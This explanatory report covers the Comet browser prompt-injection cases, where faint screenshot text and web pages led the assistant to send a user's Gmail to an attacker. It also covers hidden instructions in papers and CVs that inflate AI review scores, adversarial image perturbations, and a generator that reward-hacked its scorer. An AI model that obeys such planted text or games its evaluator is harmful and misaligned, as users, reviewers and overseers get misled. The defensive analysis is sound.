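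Brave had already reported a flaw in Comet in July 2025, involving instructions in the text of a web page. Perplexity put in a fix within two days, but a retest showed it was incomplete, according to Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*. The problem seemed to be solved by 13 August, but after publishing the details on 20 August, Brave found that similar attacks still worked and reported the flaw again. Perplexity's head of communications nevertheless said it was fixed, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*.

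Brave reported the screenshot flaw to Perplexity on 1 October and warned the next day that it would publish. Perplexity made Comet free for everyone the same day as the warning. Brave published on 21 October, and the next day Perplexity's security team called prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry".

It is still unclear whether Perplexity fixed the screenshot flaw. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, pointed out at the time that Brave's post didn't cover this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey published the following February, credits Perplexity with research on reducing prompt injection but found no published safety test results for Comet. It also notes that Comet works on its own once started, whereas ChatGPT's agent asks for approval before sensitive actions.

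Perplexity knew about the general risk before launch because it had hired Trail of Bits to look for it. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes several web pages that made the assistant send a user's Gmail messages to an attacker. Perplexity's security lead said the audit helped the company fix these vulnerabilities before launch. Brave found new ones within months, so fixing them one at a time was evidently not enough.

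### Why contrast matters more than size

Resizing a picture doesn't change the colour of a flat area, so faint text stays faint at any size, even in a preview of the copy the model receives. Larger letters are somewhat easier to see, though.

Web designers measure this kind of faintness with the contrast ratio from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard:

contrast ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) ÷ (L₂ + 0.05)

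L₁ is the luminance, or relative brightness, of the lighter colour, and L₂ is that of the darker one. Luminance is a weighted sum of the red, green and blue light in a colour, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

L = 0.2126 × red + 0.7152 × green + 0.0722 × blue

Brave didn't publish its exact colours, but the standard web colours called light blue and yellow make a useful example.

| Colour | Red | Green | Blue | Luminance |
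|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light blue (#ADD8E6) | 0.418 | 0.687 | 0.791 | 0.637 |
| Yellow (#FFFF00) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.928 |

The ratio is 0.978 ÷ 0.687, or about 1.4. Identical colours have a ratio of 1, black on white has 21, and the guidelines recommend at least 4.5 for body text.

A model receives the red, green and blue values separately. The two colours differ in blue (0 versus 0.791), but blue contributes only about 7% of luminance, so letters that look faint to a person can still differ clearly from the background in the model's input. People also see fine detail less well in colour than in black and white. Ashraf and colleagues measured a limit of 94 pixels per degree for black-and-white patterns, but only 53 for yellow and violet ones.

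At a contrast ratio of 1.4, most people who looked for large letters in these colours would find them. Brave's text may have been fainter, or the texture of the wall may have helped to hide it. Software can read even fainter text. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) found that a common text-recognition program could read letters just one brightness step away from a white background. Their contrast ratio is about 1.01, which is probably too low for anyone to see.

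### Text in the pixels and text in the file

The words in Brave's picture existed only as coloured pixels. A PDF or web page usually also has a text layer, which stores the characters along with their size, colour and position. If an author types white words on a white page, neither a person nor software that works from an image of the page can read them, because the words are the same colour as the background. Software that extracts the text layer can still read them.

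Attacks in the pixels and words hidden in the file need different checks. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) points out that a check of embedded text can miss the first, while text recognition alone can miss the second.

### Instructions hidden in research papers

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions in papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before publication, hoping to influence reviewers who handed the work to an AI model. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers, with the instructions in white or microscopic type. Ten asked for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept, and two for both. The other three outlined a review for the model, listing strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

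The true number is probably higher, since authors could hide instructions in the version they submit and remove them before posting the paper publicly.

One author planned to withdraw their paper. Another defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a trap doesn't need to benefit the author and could just as well be an instruction to review a different paper. Murray found one paper with a genuine trap, an instruction for AI reviewers to include an unusual phrase. He also found 65 CVs with hidden instructions, nearly all for the model to recommend the candidate.

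### Effects on AI-written reviews

In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) first tried one of the real instructions on GPT-4o, using two rejected papers and five reviews of each. The average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. The model also kept listing weaknesses despite the instruction not to. The researchers' own instructions worked much better.

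A larger experiment helps explain this. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added four of the real instructions, one at a time, to 100 papers submitted to the ICLR machine learning conference, and had five models score each paper from 1 to 10.

| AI reviewer | No hidden text | Plain request for a positive review | Most effective of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 5.78 | 6.97 |
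| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 6.92 | 8.94 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | 7.73 | 9.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.38 | 7.58 | 7.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 8.45 | 9.61 |

Eight of Lin's 18 papers used the plain request or a close variant, which had almost no effect on GPT-5 or Gemini. Many authors who took the risk may therefore have gained little, depending on which model their reviewers used.

Zhou and colleagues also had a model rewrite the instructions in up to three rounds, in response to the scores. This brought Gemini and DeepSeek close to 10, but GPT-5 only to about 7. These figures are somewhat inflated because they kept the highest score from any round, and scores vary by chance.

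Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss tested hidden instructions in about 500 papers accepted by ICML, another machine learning conference. They found that instructions in English, Japanese and Chinese substantially changed an AI reviewer's scores and decisions, while Arabic ones had little effect. Lin reports that hidden instructions made no difference in his test when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

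All five models in the study by Zhou and colleagues received text extracted from the PDF. The researchers note that a system that first turned the pages into images would not expose the white text to the model.

### Conferences set their own traps

In 2026 ICML used the same trick to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use AI at all but used it anyway. For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid text in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The chance of picking a particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident.

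The organisers caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. They checked every case by hand and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because a reviewer responsible for the paper had broken the agreement. Most models followed the hidden text more than 80% of the time in tests, but the true number of violations was probably higher because a reviewer could remove the text or rewrite the model's answer.

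NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. It forbids authors to do the same, describing attempts at prompt injection as "strictly prohibited" (NeurIPS, 2026), and reviewers may not share papers with unapproved language models.

Some reviewers objected to the hidden text. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that he found it in a paper after converting the PDF to a Word document. He initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the text, but withdrew his objection when he saw hidden text in a second paper. When reviewers asked about the text, the organisers told them not to penalise the authors, but other reviewers may have drawn the same conclusion as Auer without asking. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML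 effort, said it had "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of reviews pasted from AI.

The NeurIPS version may also be weaker evidence of cheating. Its phrases included "The claims of the paper", which a person might easily write, and one reviewer found the same instruction in all four of her papers. ICML's random pairs let the organisers calculate the risk of a false accusation, which they put at 0.0001 for the whole conference.

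At another conference, AAAI 2026, every submitted paper received an official AI review alongside the human reviews, according to Lin. The AI reviews give no scores, so hidden text can't raise a score directly, but it could still affect what decision-makers read.

### Comparing the text layer with the page

If a file contains words that a reader can't see on the page, software can find them by comparing the two. Murray's tool, PhantomLint, does this in four steps:

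1. It searches the text layer for passages that resemble known instructions to a model.
2. It makes an image of the part of the page where each passage should appear.
3. It runs text recognition on that image.
4. It flags any suspicious words that are in the text layer but not in the image.

This works regardless of how the author hid the words. PhantomLint found hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them, and raised only three false alarms among 3,257 papers accepted by ICML in 2025. At that rate, a conference with 25,000 submissions would get about 23 false alarms. However, Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching for common phrases similar to those the tool looks for, so the tool might miss unfamiliar wording. Collu and colleagues found that disguised instructions were harder to find by searching but could still influence models.

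Text recognition can also pick up faint words that a person can't see. The recognized text then matches the text layer, and the tool finds nothing wrong. Murray therefore blurs low-contrast areas before running text recognition, to bring the software closer to human vision.

The comparison has to happen before other software converts the PDF to plain text, because that discards the colours and positions. Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested a detector that used both a file's structure and its text. It correctly classified 95.9% of 1,946 PDFs, half of which contained hidden instructions. They generated all the files from templates, though, and don't claim the detector would do as well on real ones.

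None of this would have protected Comet's users, because a screenshot has no text layer to compare.

### Flagging faint text

For a screenshot, software could instead locate any text and measure its contrast with the background. A ratio of 1.4 would be easy to flag on a flat background but harder in a photograph, where the background changes from one letter to the next.

Harmless text is often faint too. Light grey (#CCCCCC) on white, a plausible choice for a watermark or an inactive button, has a contrast ratio of only 1.6. Flagging everything below 4.5 would produce many false alarms, while a much lower limit would let through text that most people overlook. A reasonable compromise would be to flag faint text only if it also reads like an instruction, much as PhantomLint does with hidden text. None of these studies measured how often such a check would be wrong on ordinary screenshots.

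A simpler option is to delete any text that people can't read, then pass the image to the model. Losing a watermark would rarely matter to someone asking about a web page, but it could matter to a blind user who relies on the assistant to describe everything.

### Treating everything in an image as untrusted

Brave mainly advises keeping the user's request separate from the contents of the page and never treating the page as a source of commands. This would cover visible instructions as well as faint ones, so the software wouldn't need to determine what a person can see.

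The objection is that language models have no firm boundary between the user's request and the web page. Willison (2025) points out that both reach the model as a single stream of tokens, and that nobody has shown a convincing way to make the model distinguish them. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, calls this a fundamental property of current language models. Labeling the user's text doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can imitate the labels. In the Comet audit, web page text that posed as a message from the user often fooled the assistant.

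Warnings and detectors help, but not reliably. Zhou and colleagues told DeepSeek to look for hidden instructions before scoring a paper. It detected 99% of them, and the average score fell from 10 to 7.27, close to the normal 7.06. When they wrote new instructions designed to avoid detection, DeepSeek found only 24%, and the average rose to 8.11. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even a very low failure rate is unacceptable for an assistant with access to email or a bank account. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a newer test of detectors, says models still can't always tell which instructions are untrusted.

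The advice is more useful as a rule for the software around the model. Chaikin and Sahib recommend treating the model's output as potentially unsafe once the model has read a web page, and checking each action against the user's request. They also recommend requiring confirmation for sensitive actions and granting minimal permissions. Both measures limit the damage from faint text, as they do with scaling attacks.

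These limits protect a paper review much less, because the attacker wants to change the model's opinion, which the model can give without special permission. Checking the file before the model reads it is more useful here, but authors can also influence AI reviewers without hiding anything. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points.

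## Adversarial perturbations: small changes that mislead machines and nudge people

An adversarial perturbation is a set of small pixel changes computed to mislead a model. Unlike faint text, which a person could read with more contrast, it usually contains no words, and people who notice it tend to take it for noise. It also doesn't depend on software shrinking the picture, whereas an image-scaling attack does.

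Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, altered pictures that an image classifier called AlexNet had labelled correctly. The altered copies looked the same as the originals, but AlexNet labelled every one of the published examples "ostrich". The changes averaged less than 1% of the range from black to white. To find them, the researchers looked for the smallest change r that gives the classifier f a chosen wrong label l for the image x:

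minimise the size of r, so that f(x + r) = l

Random changes are much less effective. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Computed changes a fraction of that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

The same altered image can also fool a different model, even one trained on different pictures. Among the simple digit classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues compared, images made to fool one caused error rates from 2% to 87% in the others.

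### How tiny changes add up

An attacker who can see inside a model can use its gradient to find a perturbation. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value, showing how much the model's error would grow if that value rose slightly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step method:

change = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

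J is the model's error on image x with correct label y, θ stands for the model's parameters, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of J with respect to x. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, for each pixel value, so every value moves by the same small amount, ε, which is the limit on change per pixel.

The effect is easiest to see in a very simple classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. Suppose the classifier chooses between "panda" and "gibbon", its weights have a typical size of 0.0001, and "panda" is ahead by 10 points. Moving values by one brightness level out of 255 then has these effects:

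| Values changed by one level | Shift in the score |
|---|---|
| One | 0.0001 |
| All 150,528, in random directions | About 0.04 |
| All 150,528, each in the direction that favours "gibbon" | About 15 |

In the last row "gibbon" wins by 5 points, although no value has changed by more than one level. The shift equals ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of values. More pixels therefore let an attacker produce a larger shift without making the change to any one pixel easier to see. When the changes are random, most of the small shifts cancel out.

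Goodfellow and colleagues made a real classifier, GoogLeNet, mistake a panda for a gibbon with changes about as small as an ordinary image file can record. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave much like simple sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested this and found that networks behave less like a simple sum in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic of sums is still a good guide to how small changes accumulate, but it doesn't fully explain why real networks fail.

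The 2014 paper also tested a defence, adversarial training, which adds perturbed images with their correct labels to the training set. On perturbed digits, it cut a network's error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more. When the defended network did misclassify an image, its confidence was still high, averaging 81.4%.

### Predictive patterns that people ignore

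*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a perturbation often changes patterns that help predict what a picture shows, rather than exploiting a meaningless quirk in one model. People ignore these patterns, but a classifier trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that improves its predictions.

They call a feature useful if it goes along with the correct label on average. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if:

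average of y · f(x) > 0

A useful feature is robust if it still helps predict the correct label after an attacker has made the worst small change allowed to every image. It is non-robust if an attacker can cancel or reverse its connection to the label. The shape of a dog's head is probably robust, while a faint texture common in photographs of dogs may not be.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training picture until a classifier gave it a randomly chosen label, then relabelled the picture to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", which would look like a mistake to a person. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

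| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 (small pictures, ten classes) | Restricted ImageNet (larger photos) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random, matched by a perturbation | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Always the same wrong class for each true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the perturbations had been meaningless, the second classifier would have learned almost nothing useful. The last row is harder to dismiss, because there the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The result also helps explain why one perturbation can fool several models, since models trained on similar pictures are likely to learn the same patterns.

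The theory doesn't cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates perturbations that use such patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a particular model. Ilyas and colleagues had accepted that other causes could exist.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many perturbations are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) computed perturbations for the same photograph with 270 models and averaged them. The noise largely cancelled out, leaving shapes such as the outline of a shark. When people saw only the averaged perturbations, with the contrast adjusted to make them visible, they chose the right label from 20 options 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing.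 A perturbation from a single model still looks like noise, but if it contains traces of recognisable shapes, it might affect people too.

### A glimpse of a cat

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) ran the first careful test of whether perturbations that fool machines also influence people, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They gave ten classifiers an extra layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does, then computed perturbations that fooled all ten at once. They showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random patterns to cut off further processing. Participants had to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

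The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels out of 255, which was enough for people to see. Any visible noise might cause mistakes, so the researchers needed a control with the same amount of noise. They turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbations had almost no effect on classifiers, changing fewer than 1.5% of their answers.

People made more mistakes with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones. In a later analysis of the same data, the difference was 4 to 9 percentage points.

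In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, participants might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an airplane perturbed towards "dog". People chose the targeted class more than half the time, so the perturbation affected which mistake they made. The effect was clear when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly, and the pictures generally didn't fool people who had unlimited time to look.

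### Two nearly identical pictures

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) includes the 2018 data as its first experiment, so the two papers' brief-viewing results are not independent. Its new experiments removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations, of 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels.

Each person saw two versions of one photograph side by side and had to choose, for example, the more cat-like one. Both versions showed the same thing, so people couldn't choose based on the obvious content. Cats are only one example in this table, and each experiment used four targets or pairs of targets.

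| Original photo | First version | Second version | People | Bias towards the networks' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | Perturbed to be more cat-like | Perturbed to be less cat-like | 389 | 3–5 points |
| Something else | Perturbed towards "cat" | The same perturbation, mirrored left to right | 396 | 5–7 points |
| Something else | Perturbed towards "cat" | Perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 5–7 points |

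The bias is the number of percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Larger perturbations had larger effects, but even a two-level change had a measurable effect. The bias appeared for every target in all three experiments.

The designs make up for each other's weaknesses. A cat could look more cat-like because the perturbation had sharpened the photo. The mirrored control has exactly the same amount of noise, but that noise may be easier or harder to see when it doesn't match the picture. The researchers checked this separately and found that the unmirrored versions did look more distorted, but that people weren't choosing on that basis. The test with two targets has the best safeguard, because people saw the same pair under both questions. Someone who always picked the sharper or noisier picture would give the same answer to "more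 cat-like" and "more truck-like", and the bias would cancel out. Its weakness is that people may interpret a question as strange as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat in different ways.

People were still far less sensitive than machines. With the smallest perturbations in the two-target test, people gave the answer the perturbation favoured 52% of the time. A neural network that the researchers hadn't used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time.

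In a fifth experiment, 396 people tended to choose perturbations made with self-attention networks over those made with convolutional networks, an older design that analyzes an image by combining small local patterns. The self-attention perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. Many VLMs also use self-attention in their encoders, but this experiment tested only image classifiers.

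### The case against shared perception

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers argued in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that earlier studies exaggerated how much people and machines agree. They mainly criticized a 2019 paper by Zhou and Firestone, which used images that look like abstract patterns or static but that a network confidently labels as objects such as guitars. Zhou and Firestone reported that about 90% of people agreed with the network more often than chance.

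That figure is the share of people who counted as agreeing with the network. Because there were 48 labels to choose from, matching the network on two of 48 images was enough to count. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would have met that threshold. The average person matched the network on only about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing.

Even that agreement depended on the choice of labels. With four options, people matched the network 49.8% of the time when the wrong labels were random. When the wrong labels also suited the colours and shapes in the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing. Other images, made from static, produced no agreement beyond chance. Dujmović and colleagues accepted the effect in the 2018 experiment with brief viewing but pointed out that it was small.

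The 2023 experiments answer much of this. They used ordinary photographs and reported the average bias, so a few participants who did slightly better than chance couldn't inflate the result. The effect also didn't seem to come from a few unusual images. Reversing the question for the same pair makes it hard to attribute the result to a convenient choice of labels.

But the objection is still reasonable as a point about how people and networks see. People might choose the version with a faint fur-like texture because it is the only clue available, much as they guessed from colours in the earlier study. A network switches from the correct answer to a wrong one even when other clues are available. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Their results support that, but don't show that the two use those patterns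 in the same way, or that every kind of perturbation affects people.

### What this means for a human reviewer

A moderator normally judges whether a single picture is acceptable, rather than choosing between two versions of it, and can decide most cases from the obvious content. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made few errors when classifying single pictures, even with the largest of the new perturbations. A subtle perturbation is therefore very unlikely to make a person overlook a swastika.

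A perturbation could matter more for a borderline picture. If reviewers would otherwise split evenly on an image, and the perturbation had the same 6-point effect as in the paired tests, 56 out of 100 reviewers would approve it instead of 50. That gain would hardly justify the effort for one upload, but it would change 60,000 out of a million borderline decisions. However, nobody in these experiments judged whether a picture was acceptable. The researchers also raise the possibility that perturbations could make a politician look more trustworthy, but they did not test this.

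Time pressure probably makes little difference, because even a hurried moderator sees a picture for far longer than 70 milliseconds. In an untimed version of the cat-and-dog test, people made errors 13.5% of the time with the large, visible perturbations and 8.9% of the time with the flipped control. Some of that difference may come from noise covering useful parts of the picture.

For moderation, the effect of perturbations on machines is a bigger problem than their effect on people. As with text that only a machine can read, a person who checks a harmless-looking picture can't easily tell that it is misleading the model.

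### Perturbed images and vision-language models

Current VLMs have this weakness too, partly because of their image encoders. According to *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), subtle perturbations can make a model produce a caption the attacker chose in advance or give a wrong answer to a question about an image. These attacks have also worked on closed models, so keeping a model's parameters secret is not enough to protect it.

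Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that attacks reduced the performance of undefended models almost to zero. Even a model that does very well on ordinary images may therefore be unreliable on an image prepared to mislead it.

*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview, distinguishes defences that change the model during training from those that act when it receives an image. Adversarial training remains the main example of the first kind. *T-VSS* (2026) calls such methods effective but says they typically need labelled data, a continuing supply of new adversarial images and expensive retraining. Compatibility is another problem. Developers often want to replace a VLM's encoder with a more robust one without retraining the rest, so they keep the new encoder's output close to the original's. Malik argues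 this limits how robust the encoder can become.

Defences that act on each new image need less computation. Malik found that randomly changing an image before the model processes it raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of specially trained models. A perturbation works because many pixel changes line up with the model's gradient, and random changes disturb that alignment.

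The result applies to attackers who can't see inside the system, and it may not hold against an attacker who plans for the random changes. Veerabadran and colleagues, for example, made perturbations that kept working when the picture was rotated, resized or moved, because their participants would use different screens and sit at different distances from them. A defence therefore needs testing against attackers who know about it.

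Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, vary the question and leave the image unchanged. Their method rephrases the question, splits it into smaller ones and combines the answers, because a perturbation may not produce the same mistake every time. They report consistent improvements across several models and tasks, with competitive accuracy on clean images. They also say that adversarial training often fails against types of attack that it didn't include. The drawback of their method is that the model has to answer more questions about each image.

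Even measuring how well a defence works can be difficult. One approach combines a model's readings of an image at several resolutions, which resembles the advice to give a reviewer more than one view. Other researchers attacked such a system and reported that it lost almost all of its robustness. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) replied that the attacks had used much larger perturbations than the test allowed. Within the allowed limit, the system kept an accuracy of more than 20% on a set of small images in 100 classes, though it was still wrong most of the time.

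The reply also reports that the perturbations that fooled the system "not infrequently" changed what the picture looked like to people. The system's defenders observed this informally, without a controlled experiment. If it holds up, fooling a better model may require changes that people are more likely to notice, which would make human review more useful.

For now, these defences can make attacks harder and reduce the damage, but a platform shouldn't assume a model's answer about an untrusted image is reliable.

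### Generators that learn to please a scorer

An image can exploit an automated reviewer without anyone intending it to. Developers sometimes improve an image generator with reinforcement learning, in which a separate program scores each picture and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal as:

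maximise the average of r(x₀, c)

Here x₀ is the finished picture, c is the prompt and r is the score. The formula reflects what a person would think of the picture only if the scorer happens to capture it.

In one version, the VLM LLaVA described each picture, and other software measured how closely the description matched the prompt. This worked well for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original generator had never drawn successfully. As a side effect, almost all the pictures became more like cartoons, perhaps because illustrations of such scenes are more common than photographs, or because LLaVA recognises simple cartoons more easily.

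When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to fool LLaVA by adding text that resembled the requested number instead of drawing that many animals. One image has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

When Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for pictures that were hard to compress, it eventually produced only noise. They knew of no general way to prevent this kind of failure, and chose by hand the last version of each generator before its pictures began to deteriorate. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) proposes training methods to reduce the problem.

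Anyone can see the writing in the turtle picture, so it isn't hidden content. A pattern that people overlook could raise a score in the same way, since Ilyas and colleagues showed that classifiers can rely on patterns people don't notice. Such a pattern would probably be harder to learn in this kind of training, where the generator gets only one score per picture and no gradient showing which pixels to change.

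A second scorer can expose some of the shortcuts a generator learns. Black and colleagues trained a generator with one scorer and checked it with another that rated how attractive the pictures were. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the second score began to fall within 25,000 scored pictures, a sign that the generator was starting to exploit the first scorer. This check is weaker if both scorers use similar encoders, because a pattern that misleads one may mislead the other.

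A person can help even without seeing the pattern. If they count eight turtles in a picture that received full marks for showing six, they know the scorer is wrong, even if they don't know why.

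## The European Union's ban on subliminal techniques

In experiments, perturbed photographs can shift people's choices by a few percentage points without their knowing why. The European Union's AI Act prohibits influence of roughly this kind. Article 5(1)(a), the first of the Act's several outright bans, covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness". The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

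A subliminal technique is only one of the conditions for the ban, and a hidden picture that meets it can easily fail the others. The ban therefore may not cover an image like the anime scene with a hidden McDonald's logo that X users warned about in 2023, even if the technique counts as subliminal.

### The four conditions

The article is a single long sentence, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces in full. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break it into four conditions:

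1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal technique, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
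4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

All four conditions must hold at once, and a plausible causal link must run from the technique to the behaviour to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats that link as a fifth condition. It also describes how the ban grew during negotiations. The Commission's proposal covered only subliminal techniques intended to distort behaviour. The final text adds manipulative and deceptive techniques, financial harm, harm to groups, and unintended distortion.

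The European Commission published its guidelines two days after the ban took effect. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

The Act doesn't define **"subliminal technique"**. The European Commission takes it to include sights and sounds "too brief or subtle to be noticed" that can still influence people. One of its examples is "embedded images", where a system may "hide images within other visual content which are not consciously perceived" but which the brain may still process. Another is a spoken message that a listener could hear but doesn't notice because other sounds mask it. A word masked by roof tiles is a close visual parallel, so a picture could probably count as subliminal even if viewers could have found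 the word by squinting. It is less clear whether it would count if some viewers notice the word and others don't.

A manipulative technique aims to undermine free choice, for example with background images that make people anxious. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. Either can fall under the ban even if people know about the attempt but can't resist it. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, because the Commission accepts that a system may learn such techniques in training. An image generator rewarded for clicks could in principle learn to hide cues that viewers respond to, much as the turtle generator learned to fool its scorer.

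**Material distortion** means more than a minor influence on behaviour. The Commission borrows its test from consumer law and asks how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group. Regulators need good grounds, including scientific knowledge, for thinking that the technique can change behaviour, but they don't have to show that it already has.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on each individual must also be significant, so a million trivial purchases would probably not violate the ban.

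The Act does not cover scientific research on subliminal images. People who use an AI system for purely personal purposes also have no duties under the Act unless they use the system to commit a crime. But releasing a tool as open source does not exempt its maker from the ban.

### Three hidden images

Suppose someone uses an AI system to make three pictures: a street scene that spells out a slogan when seen from across the room, an advertisement with a brand logo that viewers never notice, and a web image with an instruction that only a machine can read.

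| | Slogan | Unnoticed logo | Machine-only instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal technique | Doubtful, since people read it consciously | Probably met | Fails, since it influences software and not a person |
| Material distortion | Fails | Doubtful | Usually fails |
| Significant harm | Possible, but not through a distorted decision | Usually fails | Possible, but not through a distorted decision |

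Anyone who reads the slogan knows what it says and can accept or reject it, as with any poster. Noticing it late may surprise them but doesn't impair their judgement. A slur can hurt the people who read it, but the insult causes that harm directly, and Article 5(1)(a) covers only harm that follows from a decision the technique distorted. Most of the hateful illusions on 4chan and Telegram would therefore fall outside it, though they may break hate speech laws, which the Act leaves in place.

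A hidden message that gave voters the wrong election date would be a stronger case. It would count as deceptive, but the same message in plain type would too, so hiding it would make little legal difference.

The unnoticed logo fits the Commission's description of an embedded image almost exactly. The advertiser presumably wants to influence what people buy, which may satisfy the "objective" part of the third condition even if the logo doesn't work very well. The harm condition is the main obstacle to applying the ban, because buying a hamburger is not significant harm. The ban could apply if the logo belonged to a lender with ruinous interest rates. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that flashes brief visual cues to push people into seriously harmful financial decisions.

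According to *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the Act, common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The recital covers only practices that comply with other laws, so an advertiser who broke the broadcasting rules couldn't rely on it. Even then, a regulator would have to show significant harm.

The instruction for machines is literally beyond a person's consciousness, but the ban's condition concerns influence on people. In the attack on the Comet browser, the assistant acted by itself, and the user's decisions were not distorted. Such an attack could do serious harm, but that harm would fall under laws on fraud or computer crime.

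Hidden instructions in research papers and CVs come closer to falling under the ban, because a person may make a decision based on the misleadingly flattering assessment that the AI produces. Whether an AI system "deploys" a deceptive technique when an outsider has hijacked it is debatable, though. The Commission excludes harm from outside causes that a provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee, but providers can hardly call prompt injection unforeseeable now. A regulator would also have to show that accepting a weak paper or hiring the wrong candidate was significant harm.

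### Do unnoticed images change what people do?

Whether the logo materially distorts behaviour is partly a question for psychologists. In a typical subliminal priming experiment, researchers show people a word or picture too briefly for them to notice it, then measure how it affects a choice or reaction.

Some of these experiments do find effects. In *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, Bustin, Jones and colleagues (2015) exposed people subliminally to either "Red Bull" or the scrambled letters "Lde Ublr". The real name produced a small average increase in preference for the drink. The effect was twice as strong in people who scored high on sensation seeking (a taste for intense experiences) and absent in those who scored low. In the Dutch study of Lipton Ice, the effect had similarly depended on thirst.

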